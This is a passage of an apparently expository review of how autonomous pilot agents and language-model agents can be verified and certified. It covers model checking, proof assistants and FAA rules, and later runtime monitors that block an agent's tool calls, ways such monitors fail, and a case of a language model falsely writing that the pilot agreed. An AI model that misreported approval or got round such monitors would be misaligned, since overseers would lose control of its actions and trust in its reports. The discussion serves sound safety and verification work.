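Learning fits even less well, because the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires aircraft systems to be deterministic. Alves and colleagues give the example of the control laws that move an aircraft's control surfaces. A single law that adapted to speed and altitude could be enough, but regulators consider such laws too unpredictable. Manufacturers therefore use as many as 30 fixed laws, each certified separately, and complex rules for switching between them.

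Pilots qualify through training, supervised experience and examinations, including a test flight called a check ride. Nobody traces a pilot's decisions to written requirements. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) describes the US Navy's approval of aircraft as an engineering process and its qualification of pilots as "largely a trust process". A commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot to decide well when something abnormal happens.

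Approving an aircraft depends on this trust. Its manufacturer can assume that a qualified pilot will be flying, and most automation can disconnect when it meets conditions it cannot handle. If an agent replaces the pilot, nobody has approved the part of the system that deals with those conditions. Costello and Xu (2020), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, found no clear path for certifying a vehicle to make a pilot's decisions. They propose a preliminary approach for one such decision, choosing a landing site.

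### The argument for licensing an agent

One response is to test the agent as examiners test a pilot. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent makes decisions that pilots make now.
2. Pilots' tests are good enough to show that a person can make those decisions safely.
3. Nobody can write complete requirements for those decisions, so the methods for software are not enough.
4. An agent that passes the tests has the abilities that a person needs to pass them.

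If all four are true, a regulator could license an agent that passes.

The premise that the agent makes decisions normally made by a pilot is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but less clearly true of the air-taxi copilot, which leaves most decisions to a person. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues expected intelligent software in unmanned aircraft to make high-level decisions that human pilots normally make.

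Tests for pilots have a good record, partly because colleagues and controllers catch pilots' mistakes. A new airline pilot flies with a more experienced one, so supervision continues after the pilot passes the test.

The premise about requirements has strong support. Alves and colleagues point out that much of what pilots know is tacit, and Neogi and colleagues noted that much of pilots' routine safety work goes unrecorded. However, this is also a problem for the licensing argument, because examiners cannot test for something that nobody has identified. They can justifiably leave it out only if they have reason to think that candidates have it anyway.

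### What an examiner takes for granted

The argument therefore depends mainly on the last premise. If a candidate passes all 30 tasks in a check ride, the 3/*n* rule means that result alone rules out only failure rates above about 10%. An examiner can still pass a human candidate with some confidence, because people generalise in familiar ways. Someone who handles the throttle properly at 0.6 and 0.95 will also do so at 0.9. The copilot had a gap at 0.9, so it did not generalise this way.

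Examiners also assume that a human pilot has common sense. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote a requirement that the commander of an aircraft need not keep trying to complete a finished mission. They remark that this is almost too obvious to state for a person, but designers have to list such facts for an autonomous system. In the same project, an error in the agent's program could leave it with two different beliefs about how much fuel it had, a fault no examiner would think to test for in a human pilot.

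A supporter of licensing could reply that an agent can take far more tests than a person. If it passed 100,000 simulated check rides, the same rule would put its failure rate below 0.003%. This is an advantage, but the figure applies only to the mix of situations in the simulator, and someone still has to think to include unusual cases.

A licence for an agent would also have to cover every copy of it. A bad rule is present in every aircraft that runs the agent, so it can endanger more flights than one pilot's bad habit. A correction also reaches every copy. According to Vertical, fixed software will not repeat a mistake, but aviation can benefit from this only if regulators can certify updates efficiently. Certifying an agent that learns is harder still, because each new chunk changes the program that passed the test. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*,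 by Tate, Grier and colleagues, examines a licensing scheme that would cover such systems for their whole life cycle.

A pilot's licence also identifies someone who is responsible for the flight. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2025), a UK consultation on law reform, considers who should bear civil and criminal responsibility when a system does a pilot's work or shares it with a person. Passing a check ride would not settle who is responsible, because a regulator can withdraw an agent's licence but cannot hold the agent to account.

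Pilots' tests are therefore a reasonable minimum for an agent, but they are too weak to replace other evidence. They can also be a source of requirements.

### From pilots' tests to requirements

*Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* derives four requirements for an agent from pilots' training and test standards. The agent must be able to determine whether the aircraft's equipment is working normally, and to recover from deviations from the flight plan, unusual attitudes (such as a steep bank) and lost communications.

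For the equipment requirement, they represented existing checklists as a graph and had a Soar agent learn the best path through it. They planned to verify the learned rules before an agent used them in flight. They list three properties to check in Uppaal: the agent starts checking by a certain step, it checks every item, and it finishes within a given range of steps. A model checker covers every run in the model, whereas an examiner sees a candidate complete a checklist only once or twice. But the properties do not require the agent to recognise a bad reading, so an agent that looked at every gauge and accepted any reading would satisfy all three.

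Alves and colleagues also want agents "checked out" like pilots, in normal and abnormal conditions, including some for which the manual is not enough. They adapt four tasks from a test on the flight management system, the computer that handles an airliner's route:

| Subject | Human pilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software and navigation data | Finds the installed versions and knows whether they are current | Checks the versions automatically at startup |
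| Operating modes | Describes how three modes differ | Checks that the selected mode gives the intended display |
| Sensors | Compares the status page with other displays | Monitors the sensors continuously |
| Heading and position | Switches between magnetic and true heading and watches the displays change | Checks both headings, and compares GPS with other position data |

The agent's version of a task can test less than the pilot's version. A pilot who can explain how the modes differ will probably cope with a mode change in an unfamiliar situation, but a successful automatic check shows only that the display was right at that moment.

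Alves and colleagues propose giving the agent graded scores instead of a pass or fail, and comparing them with the scores of human pilots in the same simulator. They want the agent to do at least as well as the pilots. But their requirement for the simulation leaves the values for reliability, accuracy and proficiency as "X", which a regulator would have to fill in.

### An agent that follows the Rules of the Air

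Webster and colleagues went further in turning a pilot's duties into properties. Their agent, the Executive, takes the pilot's place in a simulated unmanned aircraft. It decides when to taxi, ask for clearance and avoid another aircraft, while a separate flight control system moves the controls. A remote pilot gives the agent its goals and can take over at any time.

The Executive is a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are its information about the world, such as its altitude. Its desires, which the programming language calls goals, are what it is meant to achieve. Its intentions are the steps it has committed to taking. Webster and colleagues stress that these terms are metaphors and do not imply human mental states. They use the terms because people naturally describe decisions this way, which makes the agent's reasons easier to inspect.

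The agent's language, Gwendolen, expresses behaviour as plans. A simplified, invented plan for avoiding another aircraft could read:

```
+intruder : { B phase(cruise) }
   <- -phase(cruise), +phase(avoid), send(planner, new_route);
```

The plan starts when the agent gains the belief that there is an intruder. The condition in braces requires the agent to believe that it is cruising. If so, the agent replaces that belief with the belief that it is in the avoidance phase and asks the route planner for a new route. The plan resembles a Soar rule, except that one plan can contain a sequence of steps.

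The checker, Agent JPF, works on this program directly, so no translator can introduce the kind of errors that affected the copilot. It runs the agent and tests the property at each step. When more than one thing could happen next, for example because a sensor may or may not report an aircraft, it explores each possibility.

Webster and colleagues give 23 properties, eight from the UK's Rules of the Air and 15 from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice that the rules leave unwritten. Two of the simplest, with B for "the agent believes", are:

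G (B intruder → F B avoiding)

G (B taxiing → B taxi-clearance-given)

The airmanship properties include checking the fuel before taxiing, cruising and landing, and changing the route when airspace closes.

The formula about intruders represents three rules, one of which requires aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. The formula omits the right turn because Webster and colleagues assume that the planner will choose a route that turns right. It also has no deadline, so an agent that began avoiding the other aircraft only after a collision would satisfy it. Both properties concern what the agent believes, and the proofs assume accurate sensors.

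### Run times, distances and a hidden fuel error

One rule forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft, so the checker needed a model that included distances. Webster and colleagues added a simple model of two aircraft approaching head-on at the same altitude. They varied the sensor's detection range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps. The agent kept the required distance in all 1,001 cases.

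They then compared this model with a detailed flight simulator, using the longest sensor range:

| | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| Model with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Model with realistic turn rate | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The model's predictions were too high both times. That did not matter here, because even 820 feet is well above the limit. But if the corrected model had predicted 550 feet and been wrong by the same amount, the simulator would have shown a violation.

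A more realistic model can also cover less of the agent's program. With a yes-or-no sensor, the checker can try both answers at every step. In a model with real positions, the two aircraft may never get into positions that trigger the sensor, so the checker never reaches the part of the program that responds to it. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different amounts of detail.

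The checker also found the error that could give the agent two fuel levels. The program added a new belief about fuel at three points in the flight but deleted the old one at only two. An agent that relied on the wrong value could approve a route without enough fuel to fly it. The error had not shown up in simulated flights because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel.

The check found a violation in under six minutes, after 28 states. After the researchers corrected the program, the proof took almost two hours and covered 365 states, or about 20 seconds per state. Uppaal, by comparison, had searched nearly 30,000 states of an ACT-R model in just over four minutes. The comparison is rough because a state of a running Java program contains much more than a state of an abstract model, but checking the program itself is clearly slow.

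Webster and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept that could contribute evidence for certification. A regulator would also need evidence about the sensors, the planner and the flight control system, because nearly every property depends on them.

### Proofs that a computer checks line by line

A proof assistant avoids the search through states. A person writes a mathematical proof with the software's help, and a small, trusted part of the software checks every step. Jensen, in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022), used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify agents written in GOAL, another language based on beliefs and goals.

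Jensen defines the agent's state as a list of beliefs and a list of goals. The beliefs must be consistent, and each goal must be achievable and not yet achieved as far as the agent believes. If the agent knew that a tank has only one fuel level, this definition would rule out a state with two.

The proofs describe each action by a statement of the form

{before} action {after}

which means that if the first condition holds and the agent attempts the action, the second condition holds next. From such statements, a person can derive properties of whole runs in temporal logic. The work grows with the number of actions and the difficulty of the argument instead of the number of states, so the method can deal with unlimited quantities that would defeat a search.

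The framework is about 2,400 lines long, and Isabelle/HOL loads it in a few seconds. A proof about one simple agent adds another 1,100 lines and takes about a minute. The proofs therefore need little computer time, but the person writing them needs expert knowledge of the tool. A failed attempt may mean only that the person has not found the right proof, whereas a model checker returns a counterexample.

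For an aircraft, Jensen's assumptions are a bigger obstacle. Jensen assumes that only the agent can change its own beliefs and goals, and that every action has a predetermined result. A new sensor reading or an answer from the pilot breaks the first assumption. Jensen also assumes that the agent will always try each action again at some point, but sets no limit on how long that takes, so a proof that a warning eventually appears would not give a deadline. Jensen's example is a simplified version of a real program, and Isabelle/HOL does not check the step from the program to its logical description. The Executive's checker is slower, but it handles messages from outside and runs the actual program.

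### Combining the evidence

Alves and colleagues mention licensing and massive testing as alternatives to current methods, but they prefer an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Unlike DO-178C, which prescribes activities without stating the reasons for them, an assurance case has to state those reasons.

For the copilot, the main claim might be that the pilot learns of a dangerous GPS error in time. It would need at least these supporting claims:

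- The Soar rules always select a warning. The evidence would be a proof in nuXmv.
- The translated model behaves like Soar. Engineers could compare runs of the two.
- The Java program displays the warning. Ordinary software tests could support this.
- Pilots notice the warning when they are busy. This requires trials with people.

Such a list makes gaps visible. For example, an assurance case would have needed evidence that the copilot checks a replacement sensor before recommending it, and the copilot failed to do this.

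Alves and colleagues also explain how proof and experience can support each other. Suppose the evidence makes an assessor 90% confident that the agent has no dangerous fault. The chance that it never fails dangerously is then at least 90%, however many flights it makes. Suppose also that a fault, if there is one, would cause a failure on one flight in 1,000. After 1,000 flights without a failure, the assessor's confidence should rise to

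0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 96%

This resembles how a pilot earns trust through supervised flying, but the initial 90% needs a justification, and the calculation is valid only as long as the agent doesn't change.

This approach does not work in some situations. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the ocean. The procedure for pilots was to hold pitch and thrust constant. An agent could do that too, but nobody can certify that it is safe to fly without airspeed data. Alves and colleagues argue that an agent which takes over a pilot's job must still try to fly the aircraft, and that regulators should accept weaker evidence for such emergencies. They add that designers must not use this exception to avoid providing strong evidence for difficult cases that need it, and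 must show that the agent will not enter its emergency mode unnecessarily.

### What regulators accept

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (September 2025) treats automation as "a tool, not a person" and advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant", which could mislead pilots about what a system can do. The FAA keeps the approval of aircraft separate from the qualification of pilots and prefers small changes to existing rules, so it is unlikely to give a program a pilot's licence under this framework.

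The framework classifies individual tasks instead of whole aircraft:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | no, it only helps | yes | yes |
| Supervised | yes | yes | yes |
| Alternative | yes | no | yes |
| Autonomous | yes | no | no |

The category helps determine how reliable the system must be and what the pilot must know. The copilot is probably assistive when it recommends a different sensor and waits for an answer. The later version, which can change the sensor after five seconds without an answer, is harder to classify. It would count as supervised if the pilot had to watch it, but the time limit exists for pilots who are not watching, so it should probably meet the requirements for alternative automation. A drone that has lost its radio link is autonomous until the link returns, and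 the FAA expects autonomous systems to behave appropriately in all possible operating conditions.

The FAA calls these guiding principles an initial step, and they do not specify what evidence would be enough to certify an agent that reasons with rules. The FAA also says that writing requirements for traditionally human tasks, such as seeing and avoiding other aircraft, is one of the unsolved challenges.

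Other bodies are working on parts of the problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a roadmap for artificial intelligence, which the FAA cites among several proposals for levels of automation. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have a joint committee on a standard for machine learning in aviation. Such a standard would be more relevant to what an agent learns from data than to its handwritten rules. In a guidebook on testing autonomy in military systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) recommends assurance cases, runtime assurance and task-by-task certification. Certification by task is closer to how pilots qualify for particular kinds of flying.

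The most concrete progress has come through the existing process for certifying aircraft. In 2022, the FAA accepted the basis on which it would certify a Reliable Robotics system for the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aircraft. This step comes before certification itself. According to AOPA's *FAA approves Reliable Robotics' path to autonomy certification*, the system is meant to control the aircraft from taxi to landing, with one pilot on board for abnormal procedures. The company applied for approval of a modification to the aircraft, so a licensed pilot must still handle the unexpected.

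The published work on the air-taxi copilot, the cargo drone and the Executive reports simulations and proofs, but no certification of any of them.

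## Language models as rule writers and decision makers

People wrote most of the rules and plans behind the copilot, the cargo drone and the Executive by hand. That work is slow, and it limits each agent largely to what its authors foresaw. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, can write such rules from a description in English, or make the decisions itself. Engineers can build one into an agent in three ways:

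- The language model writes rules in advance, and Soar or ACT-R runs them.
- The architecture runs its own rules and consults the language model when they do not settle what to do.
- The language model decides at every step, inside a cycle of memory, proposal, choice and action that ordinary software manages.

In the air-taxi copilot, a language model could write the rule for warning the pilot, answer the agent's query about an unfamiliar sensor fault, or decide each time whether to warn. The properties an engineer can still prove differ in each case.

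### Rules from a description in English

*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turns an English description of a puzzle into Soar rules. One language model, the generator, writes the rules with the help of a library of Soar documentation and examples. Soar runs them, and a second language model, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests changes. The generator then tries again.

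They tested the system on 100 versions of the water-jug puzzle, 20 of them with three jugs instead of two. A run failed if it had not reached the goal after 500,000 decision cycles.

| Source of the rules | Solved, all 100 puzzles | Solved, 30 hard puzzles | Average decision cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic handwritten rules | 84% | 47% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with one example | 55% | 20% | 20,344 |
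| Qwen-Max with one example | 66% | 47% | 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 77% | 14 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen-Max | 91% | 87% | 16 |

The shortest possible solutions average about 8 cycles. Without an example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max produced no working rules. Removing the critic from NL2GenSym lowered its success rate by 23 percentage points.

NL2GenSym's first example was the set of handwritten rules in the table, so it began with a working solution to the same kind of puzzle, which nobody would have for a new kind of aircraft. NL2GenSym's higher success rate comes entirely from the hard puzzles. The handwritten rules solved all of the other 70, while the generated rules failed on seven of them with Gemini and five with Qwen. The generated rules needed far fewer cycles at every level of difficulty, but Yuan and colleagues had not optimised the handwritten rules. The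 drop from 27,019 cycles to 14 therefore does not show that the system writes better rules than a skilled Soar programmer.

The system checks its rules only by running them. Yuan and colleagues ran each successful rule set 100 times to measure its speed. Even if all 100 runs reached the goal, they would rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

One of the generated rule sets has a flaw that a run may not expose. The rules are for measuring out 1 litre with a 7-litre and a 9-litre jug, and they prohibit any move that would recreate an earlier combination of water levels. This saves time, but it could also trap the agent. If the agent fills the small jug, pours it into the large one, fills the large one to the top and fills the small one again, both jugs are full. Emptying either would then recreate an earlier combination, and no other move changes anything, so Soar has no operator to select.

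The set also has rules that favour moves towards the goal, and these may keep the agent out of the trap. A model checker could test whether they do by searching for a reachable state in which every move is prohibited. The jugs allow at most 8 × 10 = 80 combinations of whole litres, although the model would also have to record which ones the agent had visited.

### From one architecture to another

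Language models can also translate existing rules. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate a small counting model from ACT-R to Soar and back, with six attempts in each direction. They report initial syntax errors in 67% of cases when translating into Soar and 72% when translating into ACT-R. Experts pointed out mistakes, such as a missing buffer condition, and ChatGPT revised the program until it ran, kept the original logic and counted correctly.

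Ganeriwala and colleagues report that every translation succeeded after two rounds, which is hard to reconcile with their average of 2.5 rounds for translations into Soar. The 72% figure is also impossible for six attempts. The study used ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, which are far behind current models, so its error rates are a poor guide to current error rates.

Even the best translator will not remove the differences between the architectures. Soar starts a subgoal automatically when it reaches an impasse, whereas an ACT-R model needs extra rules to do the same. A translated model can therefore count correctly but take different steps from the original, which matters if a psychologist wants to compare its timing with a person's.

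A model checker such as nuXmv can check a generated takeoff rule exactly as it would check a handwritten one, because the language model plays no part in the flight. However, the formula for the requirement needs a source independent of the model that wrote the rule. If one language model misreads "within five seconds" as "within five minutes" and writes both the rule and the formula, the proof will succeed despite the error. Generated rules also lack the links to doctrine and interviews that let reviewers trace TacAir-Soar's manoeuvres to their sources.

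### Asking for missing knowledge

When a Soar agent reaches an impasse, it lacks knowledge it needs, so this is a natural time to consult a language model. Kirk, Wray and Laird propose using language models as a source of task knowledge at these points in *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents*. The agent keeps its own memories and decision cycle, and queries the language model as an outside source.

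A language model's answer may be sensible but not suit the agent's situation. A household robot that asks where to put a dirty mug might be told "in the dishwasher" when the kitchen has none. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2023) describes STARS, a method that addresses this problem by having the agent request many answers. The agent compares them with what it knows about its surroundings and abilities, repairs those that do not fit and selects one.

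The agent completed 77% to 94% of its tasks this way without human help, and all of them when a person could also state preferences. The person mostly had to approve or reject suggestions the agent had already vetted, instead of explaining what to do. That is much less work, but it relies on the person reading each suggestion, and a pilot who has approved 50 good ones may not read the next one closely.

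A language model can also help at an earlier stage. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) use one to turn an English description of a class of problems into a semi-formal specification, which an existing reasoning system uses to solve problems in that class. The reasoning system finds the solution without the language model, but it will solve the wrong problem if the specification is wrong.

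An engineer can prove a lot about an agent that consults a language model if the engineer treats the model's answer like a sensor reading that could have any value. Suppose the copilot requests a landing site from the language model. In the model checker nuXmv, the reply can be any site on the map, including one in closed airspace, or it can fail to arrive. If a fixed rule prohibits sites in closed airspace, nuXmv can prove that the copilot never selects one, whatever the language model produces. The proof still holds if the airline later installs a different language model.

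Such a proof does not show that the chosen site is good. The engineer must also decide what the agent does while waiting for the answer. If Soar turns a bad answer into a chunk, that answer can become a lasting rule.

### A language model inside the cycle

In the third design, the language model makes the choice itself. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework for such agents, CoALA, which borrows much of its vocabulary from Soar and ACT-R. These agents have working memory, episodic memory, semantic memory for facts, and procedural memory for skills. The framework also includes internal actions, such as reasoning and updating memory, external actions, such as using a tool, and a decision process that proposes, evaluates and selects actions (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025).

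A copilot built this way might have the text "GPS and lidar differ by 40 metres, final approach" in its working memory. The language model could propose warning the pilot, waiting for another reading or comparing both readings with the inertial unit's. It would then rate the three options and choose one.

This resembles Soar's cycle, but Soar chooses by applying a fixed procedure to preferences that a programmer can read. In CoALA, the language model generates both the options and the ratings, and rewording the situation slightly might change them. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) points out that CoALA also has no set equivalent of chunking and relies on prompts where ACT-R has activation formulas.

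*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agents' memory, but criticises it for not specifying how different memories should change. For example, an agent acting as a copilot should remember a runway's length until a newer figure replaces it, but should probably gradually forget that the pilot dismissed a warning yesterday. CoALA gives these two kinds of memory different names but doesn't specify different rules for updating them. Two agents can therefore fit the framework and still behave quite differently, so engineers have to verify each agent rather than the framework.

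Older architectures can still help designers see what a language-model agent lacks. Many of these architectures share solutions known as cognitive design patterns, such as dividing a goal into subgoals or storing the result of slow reasoning for quick reuse. Many of these patterns have reappeared in language-model agents, but others are easy to leave out. For example, Soar withdraws a proposal as soon as its conditions no longer hold. A language-model agent may keep following an old plan in its working memory after the reason for the plan is gone, unless its designer adds a step for reconsidering.

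*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that designs based on cognitive models are easier to interpret than arbitrary designs or ones that language models invent for themselves. This is true of the overall layout, because a reviewer can tell what a step labelled "evaluate" is for. But the step's output still comes from a network whose weights the reviewer cannot interpret.

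### Checking the workflow

An engineer can nevertheless check the software that surrounds the language model. Many developers write such agents as a workflow graph, where each node is a step and each edge is a permitted transition. For the copilot, the graph might lead from "compare sensors" to "language model decides", then to "show warning", "pilot answers" and "change sensor". Another edge would lead from "language model decides" back to "compare sensors" for cases where the model gives no warning.

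To prove that the copilot cannot change sensors without asking the pilot, a checker can delete the "pilot answers" node and test whether any path still leads to "change sensor". If none does, every path to "change sensor" in the original graph passes through "pilot answers".

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates checks of this kind. The tool extracts the graph from programs written with any of four common frameworks, so nobody has to translate it by hand. It then looks for defects such as dead ends. In one example, an agent drafts replies to routine emails, but the developer forgot to connect the drafting step to the sending step, so the replies are never sent. The tool can also combine the graph with small automata, like the one for the three-cycle alert deadline, to check the order of events on every path.

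Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate defects. It found structural defects in five workflows and found that ten had no step for human approval. The test shows that the tool works, but doesn't measure how common such defects are in practice. The workflows had only 5 to 12 nodes each, but the structural checks took 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

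The checks are fast because they leave out how the language model decides. A proof that the copilot always asks before changing sensors holds for any language model, including one that never warns the pilot.

The result also depends on how steps are labelled. For one of the four frameworks, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it could misclassify an automatic step called "human-readable summary" as a human one. Its basic check for human approval requires only one human step somewhere in the graph. A stricter version checks for one on every path to a sensitive action, as in the copilot example.

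Writing the right formula is as hard here as it was for the copilot's rules. One of the 15 policies that Xavier and colleagues wrote is meant to ensure approval for deploying software, but as printed it requires approval to follow deployment, so a workflow that deploys the software first and gets approval later would satisfy it.

### Plans that a verifier checks first

Engineers can check more of a language model's decisions if the model has to write down a plan before acting. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its plan as a small program with steps, branches and tool calls, which are requests to outside software. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that every call meets the tool's conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the organisation's rules. If a proof fails, the model receives the error and can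 try again, up to eight times.

Suppose a customer asks an airline to cancel a booking. The language model's plan looks up the booking and cancels it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. The airline's rules also require a check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. The plan omits this check, so Dafny rejects it before anything happens to the booking.

During execution, the language model receives the plan as guidance but can depart from it, so a monitor checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule. The plan then provides alternatives to the blocked call.

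He and colleagues tried the system with four language models on 207 tasks in airline customer service, retail and file handling. It broke none of the rules. The other methods they tested obeyed all the rules in at most 93% of the tasks in any one set. To find out which part was responsible, they added the parts one at a time for the airline tasks:

| Version | Tasks without a violation, GPT-5.4-mini | Tasks without a violation, Gemini 3 Flash |
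|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 54% |
| Verified plan | 80% | 56% |
| Verified plan with reusable parts | 80% | 58% |
| The same, with the monitor | 100% | 100% |

Checking the plan prevented only a few violations, because the language models did not always follow it and some plans were only partly verified. The monitor prevented the rest. The score counts violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces, which makes the monitor's perfect score less surprising. A language model drafted these rules and people checked them, but He and colleagues still had to correct some and add others while they audited the results.

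The plans helped more with completing tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. He and colleagues conclude that safety need not reduce usefulness. The results on file-handling tasks support that conclusion less well. Without safeguards, the same language model completed 30% of these tasks but broke rules in more than half of those it completed. With the full system, it completed 19%, all within the rules.

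A verified plan can also cover required actions, which a monitor cannot enforce because it can block calls but cannot make the agent carry them out. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Dafny can reject any plan with a path that omits this read.

### When blocking works

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) sets out what must hold for a monitor that blocks calls to prevent harm. Every action must pass through the monitor, and nothing relevant may change between the check and the action. The monitor must reject every unsafe request, and if it fails, the action must not go ahead.

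The monitor also needs trustworthy evidence. It should read the pilot's answer from the display, because the language model may write that the pilot has agreed when the pilot has not. Ferrando also separates attempts from completed actions. A monitor that enters a permanent "violated" state after one forbidden request would block every later request, even though the forbidden action never took place.

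Blocking a command to an aircraft can be unsafe. When a monitor blocks the cancellation of a booking, the booking stays as it was, but an aircraft whose new command is blocked continues on its last one, possibly towards a building. A language-model pilot would therefore need a verified backup controller as well as a monitor.

### Risks that may be connected

Some rules depend on facts that software can only estimate, such as whether a document is confidential. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate the highest possible probability that an agent breaks a rule when nobody knows how errors in these estimates are related.

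In their example, an agent removes sensitive information from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to another company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive information, and file B has a 20% chance. The removal tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance that something sensitive remains from file A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of a leak is

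0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 27.2%

But the tool might fail only on files that contain sensitive information, which raises the first figure to 0.1. And the tool's failures might occur only when file B is harmless, so that the two risks never overlap. The chance of a leak is then

0.1 + 0.2 = 30%

If company policy is to block anything with a risk of 30% or more, the calculation that assumes independence lets the files through.

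An exact calculation has to consider every combination of facts, and each new fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that it never underestimates the worst case. On two sets of agent tasks, it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. In one set, it caught every case whose worst-case risk exceeded the 20% limit, while a simulation that assumed independence caught 60%.

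The researchers generated the input probabilities for these tasks at random, so the results support the mathematics but don't show how often real agents leak information. The method also assumes that an attacker cannot make the tools fail more often, which is doubtful if a tool reads text that the attacker wrote.

The same caution applies to a copilot that uses one language model to check another. Two copies of the same network may well misread the same instructions from air traffic control, so the second copy may add little to safety.

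### Range and inspection

Current language-model agents can do far more kinds of work than any agent with handwritten rules. He et al. list uses in software engineering, scientific discovery, customer service and office automation, and one language model can often do all of these. TacAir-Soar's developers spent about two years on an agent that was competent mainly at fighting beyond visual range. A language model can also act on an unusual request from a controller or a memo that nobody anticipated, whereas a rule-based agent needs a rule written for it in advance.

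Handwritten rules make a decision easier to explain or guarantee. A reviewer can find the rule that made the copilot stay silent at a certain GPS error, and nuXmv can try every combination of readings in its model. If a language model makes the same decision, an engineer can prove which actions the surrounding software allows, but has to rely on testing to find out which one the language model will choose.

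The experiments with NL2GenSym, Agentproof and Soteria involved puzzles, office workflows and customer service, so they provide little evidence about flying. Even Soteria's airline tasks are about bookings, where an agent can pause to think before acting.

A fair comparison between a language-model pilot and a rule-based one would put both in the same simulator, with the same instruments and time limits. It would test them on familiar faults, for which the rule-based agent has rules, and on emergencies that neither agent's designers had seen. The researchers would also have to time each decision and repeat each situation with small changes in wording, because a language model that chooses correctly once may choose differently the next time.
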